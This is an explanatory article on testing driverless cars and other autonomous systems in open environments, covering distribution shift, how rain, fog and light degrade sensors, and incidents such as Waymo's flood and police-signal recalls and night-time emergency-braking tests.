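# Testing AI systems in open environments, where bystanders and natural conditions affect how they behave

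## What makes an environment open

In an open environment, the makers of a system do not control the people or physical conditions and cannot fully list them in advance. Public streets, parks, hospital corridors and private homes are open to some degree. This matters to engineers of robots, driverless cars and other systems that act with little human supervision, because they can test these systems only against conditions that somebody thought of or happened to record.

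When a driverless car approaches a pedestrian crossing on a city street, its maker has chosen the sensors, written or trained the software and decided how fast the car approaches, but has not chosen the low sun behind the crossing, the wet asphalt that reflects it, or the van stopped half on the kerb. Somebody on the pavement may be waiting to cross or for a friend. A road crew may have covered the painted stripes overnight, and a police officer may wave traffic through a red light. The city may later install a type of signal that did not exist when the car went on sale. Each of these changes what the sensors register, what the car ought to do, or both.

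The sun and the wet road are natural conditions, physical circumstances that nobody sets. The people are either users or non-users. A passenger is a user because the car serves them, and an employee who directs the car remotely is a user because they operate it. The pedestrian, the road worker and the police officer are non-users, who affect the system or feel its effects but neither operate it nor receive its service. These labels describe roles, so a passenger who gets out and walks round the front of the car becomes a non-user. A maker can give users a manual, a training course or terms to accept, but it can't rely on these with non-users, most of whom never agreed to share a road with the machine. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) write in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report on a workshop of 30 participants, that a system's requirements still have to consider people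 whom the system affects without directly involving them.

In a closed environment, by contrast, the operator restricts access, conditions and possible events tightly enough to list them and enforce the list. The usual example is a factory production line. JST's *Real-World Robotics* (2022), a strategy paper from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, gives three reasons why robots that work well on such a line fail outside it: their sensors cannot acquire all the information, the elements of the scene affect one another in ways that are hard to model, and the situation changes from moment to moment. According to Farrell and colleagues, closed factories and warehouses still supply the clearest successes. Driverless taxis do run on public streets, but the comparison is about how strong a safety claim engineers can defend. Once a system leaves the closed setting, according to *Out-of-Distribution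 Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), developers can no longer concentrate on guaranteeing performance within known parameters and have to detect and handle inputs that nobody foresaw.

### Four questions

Some environments are more open than others. Four questions can be used to judge how open a setting is, and the answers for a fenced factory cell, a hospital corridor and a public street differ as follows.

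| Question | Fenced factory cell | Hospital corridor | Public street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter? | Trained staff, through a gate that stops the machine | Staff, patients and visitors; the hospital can turn some people away | Anyone |
| Who sets the physical conditions? | The plant | The hospital sets light and temperature, but spills and abandoned trolleys happen anyway | Nobody sets the weather or daylight; several bodies maintain or dig up the road |
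| Can anyone list the possible events? | Very nearly, and the fence enforces the list | The routine ones; emergencies break the routine | No |
| Does the setting change after release? | When the plant decides | Yes, often without word to the robot's maker | Continually |

The factory cell is near the closed end of the scale only while its fence and gate switch work. If a maintenance worker props the gate open and bypasses the switch, the environment becomes a little more open. The hospital corridor is harder to place. The hospital controls much of it, but the people in it include patients who are confused, in pain or lying on a trolley, and a robot's maker can assume very little about how they will react.

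A useful list of events does not have to contain everything imaginable. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) uses snow as an example in its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023). A developer may reasonably decide that a system need not handle snow in summer, but it does have to handle spring snow in the Tokyo area, even though that is rare enough to be missing from the training data. On a public street, nobody can be sure of having thought of every rare event the system must handle. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) points out that the operating environment itself may be underspecified, or even unknown, at the time of design.

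The answers also depend on the system, so the same building can be fairly closed for one system and fairly open for another. Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, a prototype aid for emergency-department triage whose developers worked with clinicians and patients from the York and Scarborough hospitals in England. DAISY applies rules specified by clinicians to four categories of information (vital signs, demographic details, reported symptoms and anatomical information) and leaves the final judgement to a clinician. Space hardly affects its task, and its time limits are relaxed. A delivery robot in the corridor outside the same department must handle most of what those four categories leave out.

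### Whether openness is a machine-learning problem

Many systems that work in open environments rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. Three engineers at DENSO, a Japanese maker of car parts, distinguished the problems of open environments from those of machine learning.

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2018), in *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance*, divided a driverless car's technology into three levels: the complete system in the vehicle, its subsystems for perception, planning and control, and the learned models inside those subsystems. They observed that only the complete system comes into contact with the physical environment. They therefore wanted the system's designers and testers to rely more on data about that environment than on theoretical assumptions.

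In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) sort system-level difficulties by origin. Some come from the learned models, which have no design specification and whose outputs can change drastically after a slight change of input. Others come from the open environments in which vehicles run. These include the difficulty of capturing physical surroundings and user behaviour in requirements, and the unmanageable amount of road testing that statistical proof would take. They do not formally define "open environment". They claim that an open environment problem is "not directly related to machine learning", but they count it among the challenges of machine-learning systems because developers use learned models "to capture these complex environments".

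Their example of pedestrian detection shows what they mean by capturing. Pedestrians may be young or old and may carry bags or umbrellas, and nobody can write down precisely which variations an emergency-braking function has to cover. Developers instead collect pictures and train a model to find the pattern. On this account, they use machine learning because the environment is open. The same variety makes it hard to state the operational design domain, the conditions for which the makers designed the system.

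Later work supports the separation. AIST names streets and public spaces as open environments and says that no device or software, learned or not, can respond correctly to every condition there. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from TU Braunschweig and several German companies, reaches much the same view. It responds to safety researcher Philip Koopman's slogan that machine learning "breaks the Vee", meaning the V-model, the standard picture of engineering as an orderly passage from requirements through design to verification. Nolte and colleagues argue that the uncertainty of the open world strains this process whatever technology the engineers use. A car that ran entirely on handwritten rules would need an equally careful account of what it might meet, and some uncertainty would remain however good the account was.

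Learned models do make matters worse in one respect. A programmer who writes rules has to analyse the conditions first, but a model can be trained without that analysis. AIST warns that projects may then omit it, and therefore asks for a study of the environment early in the design. The DENSO engineers encountered a related problem when they examined SQuARE, an international standard for measuring software quality. They checked 366 of the quantities that the standard uses against four characteristics of learned models, 1,464 pairs in all, and found a problem in only 20. One of the 20 involves the total number of distinct contexts of use that a product requires, which an engineer needs to calculate what fraction of them the product handles. With a learned model, the engineer has no written list of contexts to count, because the model's preconditions are implicit in its training data.

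### Changing data and distribution shift

"Open environment" also has a separate meaning in machine learning. *Open-environment Machine Learning* (Zhou, 2022) calls an environment closed when the important factors of the learning process stay fixed, and open when they change. Zhou discusses four such factors: the classes a model has to tell apart, the features (kinds of measurement) it receives, the distribution of the data, and the objective people use to judge the model.

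For example, sensors in a forest may send signals to a model that identifies tree diseases. An invasive insect brings a disease new to the region, which adds a class. Some sensors run out of battery and the operators install new ones, which changes the features. In Zhou's related example of placing sensors, the operators first want accuracy, but once it is high enough they want to save energy, which changes the objective.

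The remaining factor, and the best known, is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. For example, a model built from signals received in summer may make more mistakes in winter because the signals look different, although no part of it has broken. Ordinary testing can easily miss this. As Kuwajima and colleagues note, developers commonly split one collection of data at random into a training part and a test part. The two parts then resemble each other, but how either relates to the data in operation remains unknown. The summer model would score well if developers tested it on summer readings they had held back.

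Zhou distinguishes several forms of shift. Write *x* for the input, here the sensor readings, and *y* for the correct answer, here the disease.

- In covariate shift, P(*x*) changes while P(*y* | *x*), the chance of each answer given the input, stays the same. Cold-weather readings become common, but any given reading still means what it meant before.
- In prior probability shift, P(*y*) changes, as when an outbreak makes one disease much more frequent.
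- In concept drift, P(*y* | *x*) itself changes. A reading that pointed to sick leaves in July might point to ordinary leaf fall in November.

More winter readings would help with covariate shift. But under concept drift, the old summer examples mislead the model unless the developers add an input, such as the date, that distinguishes the two situations.

Both kinds of change occur on streets. Farrell and colleagues mention people carrying umbrellas, whom the data may under-represent, and new forms of road furniture, for which a model may have no category. Zhou's idea of openness overlaps with the idea of a setting beyond the maker's control, but they are not the same. A program that forecasts a shop's sales could face an open environment in Zhou's sense with no bystanders present. A crossing where all four of Zhou's factors held steady for a month would still be beyond the maker's control,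 because anyone could step into the road.

The remedies differ as well. Zhou concentrates on models that update themselves as data arrive. Many of the methods assume that the present resembles the recent past, which suits gradual changes such as the seasons better than sudden ones such as a burst water main. Zhou accepts that learning is not always possible when the data can change arbitrarily at every moment. For new classes, Zhou has the model report an unfamiliar instance and learn the class after a few encounters. This is reasonable for tree diseases but much less so for a car, where one of those encounters may be a collision. Zhou also wants the error on common inputs to be small with high probability. The error on rare inputs may be larger but must never exceed a fixed limit. This is a sensible target for systems used on a street, though nobody can measure the error on inputs that have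 yet to occur.

### Why nobody can write it all down

*On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) argues that developers cannot fully escape these difficulties by describing the job and the setting thoroughly. The paper, by four engineers from the German supplier Bosch, calls a setting an open context when it has infinitely many characteristics, possible interactions and effects, and keeps developing after the product's release. It argues that nobody can completely express a system's purpose (say, automated driving on a motorway), its context (German motorways in daytime) or its realization (the technical system that engineers actually build), and that what a developer writes about one depends on the other two.

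The purpose people state for a system can differ from the one they mean. Poddey and colleagues call the stated version the intended purpose and the unstated expectation behind it the aimed purpose. For example, "Give way to pedestrians at crossings" is a good statement, but it does not settle whether the car should stop for someone waiting at the kerb for a friend. Most people could say what they expect in that scene, but they cannot go through every scene in advance, so the written expectation stays abstract and different engineers fill in the details differently.

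The context is too large to record whole, so developers have to select the part that matters, which depends on how the system is built. Metal structures along a road may matter to a car that uses radar, while heat radiation may not. If the car has a heat-sensing camera, different facts about the same road become relevant. This is one reason test mileage may not represent use, because a sample of driving that covers what matters to one set of sensors may leave out what matters to another.

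A complex system's behaviour arises from how its components interact. The engineers who built it reason with a simplified picture of what it does, and that picture can be wrong.

Nobody can list everything that might happen even to a ladder, so an incomplete list is arguably not enough reason to keep a product off the market. Poddey and colleagues in effect accept this. They say that no complex system in an open context will ever be perfectly valid, and they ask only that it bear no unreasonable risk. The infinity of the context is perhaps the less useful part of their argument. The dependence among the three parts matters more in practice, because a team that changes a sensor, or extends the service from day to night, has to reconsider descriptions it had regarded as finished.

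### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, and the difference matters more in open environments. Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks whether the specification and the resulting system fit the purpose and the world. Poddey and colleagues explain the relation with a thought experiment. If an all-knowing observer could list every combination of purpose, context and realization as valid or invalid, engineers would only need verification, because they could compare their system with the list. The operator of a fenced factory cell can get fairly close to such a list.

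A gap in a driverless car's specification can be fatal. Nolte and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a driverless car travels along a straight city street with one lane in each direction and a row of parked vehicles at the side. A pedestrian hidden between two of the vehicles is about to step into the road. The specification covers pedestrians and parked vehicles, but not hidden areas that may contain a pedestrian. The car keeps to its lane at a speed that leaves too little room to brake. It could satisfy every written requirement about pedestrians it can detect, and so pass verification, and still hit this one. Nolte and colleagues call the pedestrian's presence in the hidden area a triggering condition, meaning a circumstance that exposes a weakness and leads to unsafe behaviour even though nothing has broken.

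They trace the fault to an insufficient description of the environment, which would be the same fault with or without learned software. To fix it, the developers add hidden areas to the car's model of the world and require the car to respond to people who may be in them. If the car uses learned models, the training data must also contain labeled hidden areas.

More testing might not have revealed the omission, because developers usually base their tests on the same simplified picture of the world as the design. A team that never thought of the hidden pedestrian would leave that case out of both the specification and the tests, and the car would pass. Poddey and colleagues call the result a misleading argument and consider it much more harmful than missing evidence, because the passed test appears to support a false assumption.

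## How weather, light and terrain cause failures

Rain can make a driverless car fail in three ways. It can weaken or distort the signals that reach the sensors. It can make a street look unlike the pictures used to train the car's models, even when the sensors work well. It can also flood the road, so that the car ought to stop where it would normally drive on. Light, snow and terrain cause the same three kinds of failure. Engineers need to tell these apart because the first calls for a better or cleaner sensor, the second for more varied training data, and the third for better decision-making.

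Weather, light and terrain can cause failures even when no part is broken. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort car sensor faults by origin and separate weather and light from failures of hardware, calibration and software. They point out that ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics, while a different safety standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as built but perform too poorly for the circumstances.

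### Weaker and distorted signals

Many driverless cars combine three kinds of sensor, which natural conditions affect differently. A camera records the light from a scene. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. A radar does something similar with radio waves.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops in the air lower contrast; drops on the window blur the picture | Drops scatter the pulses and return false points | Light rain has little effect; heavy rain weakens echoes and adds false ones |
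| Fog | Distant objects fade into grey | Droplets scatter most of the light and return false points close to the sensor | Very little loss in the air, but water collects on surfaces |
| Snow | Flakes hide objects | Flakes return false points | Less loss in the air, but packed snow can cover the sensor |
| Low sun | Glare washes out part of the picture | Sunlight from behind an object adds noise | No direct effect |
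| Dirt | Hides or blurs part of the view | Blocks or scatters the pulses | A wet or dirty film weakens the signal |

Fog affects lidar more than radar because lidar uses much shorter waves. According to *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset of foggy drives, fog droplets measure about 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre. Car radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, so the droplets barely disturb them. The same droplets strongly scatter lidar light, which has a wavelength of about one thousandth of a millimetre.

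For cameras, *FogDrive* uses a standard formula from atmospheric optics:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the light that an object would send to the camera in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and I is what the camera records. The fraction t of the object's light that gets through shrinks exponentially with the distance d, and β is larger in thicker fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which the air removes 95% of a beam of light. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) reports a visibility of 49 metres on one foggy morning at Cardington in England. In such fog, only about 22% of the light from a car 25 metres away would reach a camera. A lidar pulse crosses those 25 metres twice, so about 5% of it would return even if the car reflected all of it straight back.

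Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, tested all three sensors in a hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, where they could switch rain, fog and lighting on and off. An Audi drove towards the sensors from 20 metres away. The lidar received about 14,000 returns from the ground in dry air, 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog. The fog cut visibility to 8 metres, and droplets close to the lidar stopped many pulses from reaching the ground. In the rain, puddles deflected the lidar's pulses. The radar detected the Audi in every condition, but it also picked up raindrops, out to about 5 metres in light rain (16 millimetres an hour) and 11 metres in heavy rain (98 millimetres an hour).

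*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) adds artificial rain and fog to its camera and lidar data but not to its radar data, on the grounds that weather has a negligible effect on radar. This is reasonable for fog droplets in the air, but less so for heavy rain, because raindrops can be millimetres across, much closer to the radar's wavelength.

The outdoor measurements at Cardington support this qualification. Smith and colleagues, from the National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office, ran a test site there from January 2022 to March 2024, with fixed sensors facing targets up to 250 metres away. During a storm in October 2022, rain fell at more than 100 millimetres an hour, with some hail. The radar echo from a target 175 metres away dropped by 20 decibels, a hundredfold loss of power, and the target almost disappeared. Across that day's rain, the radar lost about 1.6 decibels for each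 additional 10 millimetres an hour. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) calculates that rain degrades radar slightly more than lidar in relative terms, which seems to contradict the Ingolstadt result. Distance may explain part of the difference. Over 20 metres there isn't much rain between a radar and a car, so a short indoor test can make radar look better than it would on a fast road.

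Water on sensors and their targets can degrade sensor readings as much as water in the air. Later on the day of the storm, rain of less than 7 millimetres an hour fell at Cardington for several hours. The camera's pictures were at times less sharp than they had been in much heavier rain, because drops had settled on the window of its housing. All three sensors took time to recover after the heavy rain ended, probably because the windows and targets were still wet. In a separate fog, the radar signal weakened all morning although visibility stayed much the same, which Smith and colleagues attribute to water building up on the targets and the sensor. A weather report of no rain is therefore poor evidence that a car's sensors are working properly.

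The amount of rain does not reliably predict how much lidar performance worsens either. Kim, Park and Kim (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation*, found on a real road that detection worsened in rain of 10 to 40 millimetres an hour and in fog. But Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, describe artificial-rain experiments with differing results. In one, the number of lidar points on a target fell as the rain grew heavier, then partly recovered at 120 millimetres an hour, apparently because the facility had used different nozzles, which changed the size and spread of the drops. In another, the echoes grew weaker but their number hardly changed. At Cardington, the number of points on the target rose during the storm while their brightness fell, so a developer who counted only points would have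 concluded that rain improved the lidar.

Good measurements of snow and dirt are scarcer. Cardington had very little snow, and its sensors stood still in a field, where they collected no mud or spray from other vehicles. Moving cars probably have more trouble with wet and dirty sensor windows than Smith and colleagues recorded.

### Clear pictures of unfamiliar scenes

A model can also fail on a sharp picture. A wet road reflects traffic lights, headlamps and people, so they appear a second time, upside down. A model trained mostly on dry roads may detect a pedestrian who isn't there, or fail to detect the painted lines among the reflections. Snow hides the lane markings that the model relies on, and the sensible path may follow the wheel tracks of earlier cars, which may not line up with the lanes underneath.

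These failures are mostly cases of covariate shift, like the cold-weather readings from the forest sensors. *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a detector trained mainly in sunshine that struggles in rain or fog. Rain and fog make the scene unfamiliar to the detector and also remove detail from the image. One rough way to separate these causes is to show the image to a person. If they easily find a pedestrian the detector missed, the image contained enough information and the detector failed to use it.

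Terrain can cause recognition failures in any weather. *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* (Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that recognises people in front of buildings but misses them in front of parkland. The example is an illustration, not a measured result, but the mechanism is plausible. If nearly all the pedestrians in the training pictures stand in front of buildings, the model may learn to rely on walls and windows as well as on arms and legs. An average score can hide this weakness, because a model tested on thousands of city pedestrians and a handful in parks can score well even if it misses everyone in the parks.

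The name of a condition can also be misleading. Sezgin and colleagues ran an object detector on their camera pictures and found that it often missed the Audi in the dark, although nearly half of its training pictures showed night scenes. Those scenes probably looked quite different from the test, because pictures of night traffic usually include street lamps or the headlamps of the car carrying the camera, while the only light in the test hall came from the Audi itself. The dark pictures were also the blurriest, perhaps because of a longer exposure, so poor image quality probably contributed to the misses.

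Developers can imitate some of these changes with image-corruption benchmarks, which add blur, fog or snow to ordinary photographs. But a filter that draws snowflakes over a street doesn't hide the lane markings, as real snow can.

### Detecting a flood and driving into it

On 20 April 2026, heavy rain caused flooding in San Antonio, Texas. An empty driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The flood washed the car into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident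 in San Antonio* (2026).

That same day, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars may operate. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. On 24 April its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. According to the filing, a car with the defect "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane. The company also suspended operations in San Antonio for weeks, its longest shutdown up to then (The Washington Times, 2026). The restrictions were an interim remedy. Waymo was still developing the final one on 11 May, when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) and asked the company to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

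The cause field in the filing is blank, so outsiders can't tell why the car kept going. Perhaps the planning software treated slowing down as enough for any water, or the perception software gave it only a weak warning that the water was too deep. Slowing down is the right response to most water on a road, and a car that stopped for every puddle on a 40 mph road might be hit from behind. Whether to stop depends on the water's depth and current, but a car's sensors mostly register the surface.

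Whatever the cause, the car would have passed a test that measured only whether it detected the water, so detection and response need separate tests. To test detection, engineers can vary the depth of the water and the light, and check what the perception software reports. To test the response, they can give the planning software a correct report of a flooded lane and check whether and where the car stops, and whether it finds another route. They should also repeat this with uncertain reports, since the depth of a flood will rarely be certain as a car approaches. A test of the whole car is still necessary, but it can't replace the other two, because a car might stop at the water's edge only because its software misclassified a reflection as a solid obstacle, and then drive into the next flood.

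In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a partial automation system that relies on cameras and requires a driver to supervise it, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, NHTSA (2026) had counted nine crashes and widened the inquiry into an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. The regulator is examining whether the software fails to detect that its view has deteriorated, and whether it warns the driver early enough to respond. The software could detect the problem promptly and still warn the driver too late. An engineering analysis is a stage of the investigation and does not establish that the cars have a defect.

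### Room lighting in Thai eye clinics

Light caused a similar problem indoors in an early field study of medical AI. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports on a Google system used in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed the back of each patient's eye, and the system looked for damage caused by diabetes. These photographs come out best in a dark room, where the pupil opens wide. Only two clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken. At the others, nurses often worked with the lights on, and some photographs came out dim or blurred.

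The developers had designed the system to reject pictures that it could not grade reliably. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838, or 21%. The detection step worked as intended, since a guess based on a bad picture could have missed a disease that causes blindness. But patients whose pictures were rejected were then referred to a specialist, which could mean a journey to another clinic and a day off work, even if their eyes were healthy. A laboratory test on good photographs would not have shown how many pictures the system would reject or how the rejections would affect patients.

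Those results came from an early version of the service and do not describe eye screening today. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) followed the system at nine sites in Thailand's national screening programme and found that it caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, against 85% for the retina specialists who checked the same patients. Brant and colleagues (2025) studied its routine use at 45 sites in southern India and found that it caught 97% of severe cases. Neither team set out to measure the effect of room lighting, but together their results show that the system could be accurate in ordinary clinics as well as in the laboratory.

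### Combined conditions and shared weather

Conditions often occur together, and their combined effect can be worse than one would expect from testing each separately. At night a car depends heavily on its headlamps. Rain scatters some of their light back towards the camera, and the wet road reflects much of the rest forwards, away from the car, so the painted lines look faint. The wet road also reflects oncoming headlamps into the camera. Testing rain by day and darkness on a dry road would miss this interaction. The effects of one condition can also last into the next, as when a low sun comes out while the road is still wet and drops remain on the camera's window.

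Possenti and colleagues put such combinations in a separate category, "synergistic" faults, and find that earlier researchers had considered them only marginally. Their effects are hard to separate, partly because natural conditions change together. The heaviest rain at Cardington fell before sunrise, so darkness hid the camera's target and Smith and colleagues could not isolate the rain's effect on the picture.

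Bad weather also weakens the protection that engineers expect from having several sensors, because it can impair them all at once. Suppose that a camera, a lidar and a radar each miss a pedestrian once in 100 encounters. If the misses were independent, all three would miss the same person once in a million encounters. But suppose 1% of encounters take place in a violent storm, during which each sensor misses half the time, and that in other weather each misses about once in 200. Each sensor still misses about 1 in 100 overall, but in the storm all three miss together one time in eight, or about once in every 800 encounters of all kinds. In this invented example, a rare condition makes a joint failure more than a thousand times as likely without changing any single sensor's average miss rate.

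When a storm crosses a city, hundreds of cars in a fleet may meet flooded roads within the same hour. Cars with identical software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas human drivers will respond in different ways and some will turn back. Waymo's recall covered all six cities where it operated, although the filing describes only one event in one of them. Waymo also paused service in four cities after its cars repeatedly drove into floodwater, according to headlines in *Waymo issues software recall to make robotaxis safer around flooded roads*, from the news aggregator Feedbagel.

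Even cars that respond safely can cause trouble if they all do so at once. Many driverless cars have a fallback in which they stop and ask a remote employee for help. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 needed three minutes of help every ten hours, five employees would be busy on average, so a staff of ten should normally be enough. But if a storm made 300 cars ask for help at once, the last of them would wait about an hour and a half, possibly in a traffic lane or in rising water. A developer who tests the fallback on one car at a time will not discover this problem.

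## How people who are not users change what the system does

Unlike rain or darkness, people have intentions and respond to what a driverless car does. Non-users influence a system in four ways. Their appearance affects whether its models recognise them. Some have authority, so a raised hand from them can change what the system should do. People also learn how the system behaves and adjust their own behaviour to it. A few deliberately try to stop or mislead it.

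One person can affect the system in more than one of these ways. A car has to recognise a police officer in a reflective vest as a person before it can respond to the officer's hand signals. Engineers still need to separate the four because they call for different tests. A mannequin on a test track can show whether a car recognises a certain outfit, but it can't show how people behave once they learn that the car always stops.

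### Appearance: reflective clothing and automatic braking

Road workers and cyclists wear reflective clothing so that drivers can see them at night. Strips on the limbs and joints work especially well, because drivers recognise their movement as that of a person walking. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested whether such clothing also helps automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its sensors detect someone ahead. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation that rates cars for safety.

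The tests used three small SUVs from 2023 (a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester). All three cars' systems relied on cameras, and two also had radar. Each car approached a crossing at 25 mph in the dark while an adult-sized mannequin moved across from the near or far side. The mannequin wore white clothes, black clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective running jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The street lighting was off, at 10 lux or at 20 lux, the level that the US government recommends for crossings. The cars used low beams, except in a few runs that combined high beams with a mannequin in black and no street lighting.

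The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 runs, but they differed greatly. The Subaru hit it once in 53 runs, while the Honda hit it in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each combination. These are the low-beam results for the Honda and the Mazda:

| Clothing | Honda, no street lighting | Honda, 10 lux | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, no street lighting | Mazda, 10 lux | Mazda, 20 lux |
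|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 9% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 95% | 62% | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither car slowed for the mannequin with reflective strips. Under the brighter street lighting, both slowed for the same black clothes without strips, so adding strips that help human drivers see pedestrians eliminated the braking. The other results followed no clear pattern. The Honda did better for white clothing at 10 lux than at 20. The Mazda's best low-beam result was for a mannequin in plain black, which human drivers find hard to see. A tester who varied only the clothing or only the lighting could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about its effect.

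Nobody knows why the strips had this effect. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have registered bright strips on black cloth as separate pieces rather than one person. They did not test real safety clothing, which usually has strips on fluorescent orange or yellow that might keep the outline whole. They tested only three cars, with at most three runs of each combination, so their results can't show how common the problem is. However, the Subaru, which was already on sale, coped with nearly all of these outfits.

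In later tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation, cars avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. But when AAA dressed pedestrians in the high-visibility clothing that roadside-assistance crews wear, the effect at night ranged from better avoidance in some systems to a complete loss of detection in others.

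The test mannequins may be part of the problem. IIHS dresses them in black shirts and blue trousers for its standard test. The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's earlier night-time evaluation. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage carmakers to design narrowly for them, and they recommend adding outfits that change the mannequin's visibility and shape. They have no evidence that Honda or any other carmaker did this on purpose. It could happen unintentionally, because engineers keep adjusting a system until it passes the test they have. Testers could reduce the effect by keeping some of the outfits secret.

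### Authority: police officers and emergency scenes

A self-driving car can recognise a person and still misjudge that person's authority to direct it. In November 2026, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars respond when someone directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car was obeying an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, writes that this recall and a second one over closed freeway lanes both appear to cover the company's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

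Neither account explains what hid the officer or which signal the officer had given. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, which suggests the officer had told the car to wait. If so, the software may have treated the order as over once the cameras lost sight of the officer. A human driver whose view is blocked by a passing bus will normally keep waiting until somebody lifts the order to stop.

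Remembering the officer's last signal would not be enough, because the officer may wave the car on, hand over to a colleague or leave while the bus is in the way. A car that waited indefinitely would then block the junction. A useful test therefore has to vary how long the officer stays hidden and what the officer does in the meantime. Testing whether the car recognises a raised hand would not reveal whether it forgets the signal or waits too long once the officer is hidden.

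Another crash at a junction under police control shows that a crash report may leave the cause unclear. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's account of a collision in Austin, Texas, in May 2026. A Waymo stopped at a junction where officers were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear and drove in at 8 mph. It collided with another car that an officer had directed into the junction. Nobody reported an injury. The Waymo may have treated the junction as an ordinary stop and looked for a gap, or it may have misread a signal meant for somebody else. Waymo's account does not mention a hidden officer, so this may not be the collision that led to the recall.

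Obeying a traffic officer involves several judgements, and a car can get any of them wrong. It has to pick out the person directing traffic from everyone else at the junction, decide whether that person has authority, and work out whether a gesture is meant for it or for the car behind. It also has to interpret the gesture and decide how long it applies. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, adds that someone who is not a police officer might wave a car through a red light, and that an officer might send a robotaxi down a road where its maker does not allow it to drive. In the first case, a car that obeys too readily is dangerous, but one that obeys only people in uniform may ignore a road worker, or a passer-by keeping traffic away from an injured cyclist.

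Police sometimes direct traffic without hand signals. Hogan describes the rolling roadblock, in which a California Highway Patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane to hold back the traffic behind it. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car. A Waymo that encountered one in November 2026 tried to get past. The police car had closed the road without any change to the signs or painted lines.

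On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. The agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter went to the whole industry, but Waymo was plainly its main target, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Waymo was then running driverless cars in 11 US cities.

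In one such incident, described by Smy of the Australian site CarExpert, a Waymo carrying passengers came to a junction in Los Angeles where patrol cars with flashing lights blocked the road and officers had their guns drawn. The Waymo turned into the scene and drove past a suspect lying face down. It didn't hit anyone, so it would have passed a test that counted only collisions.

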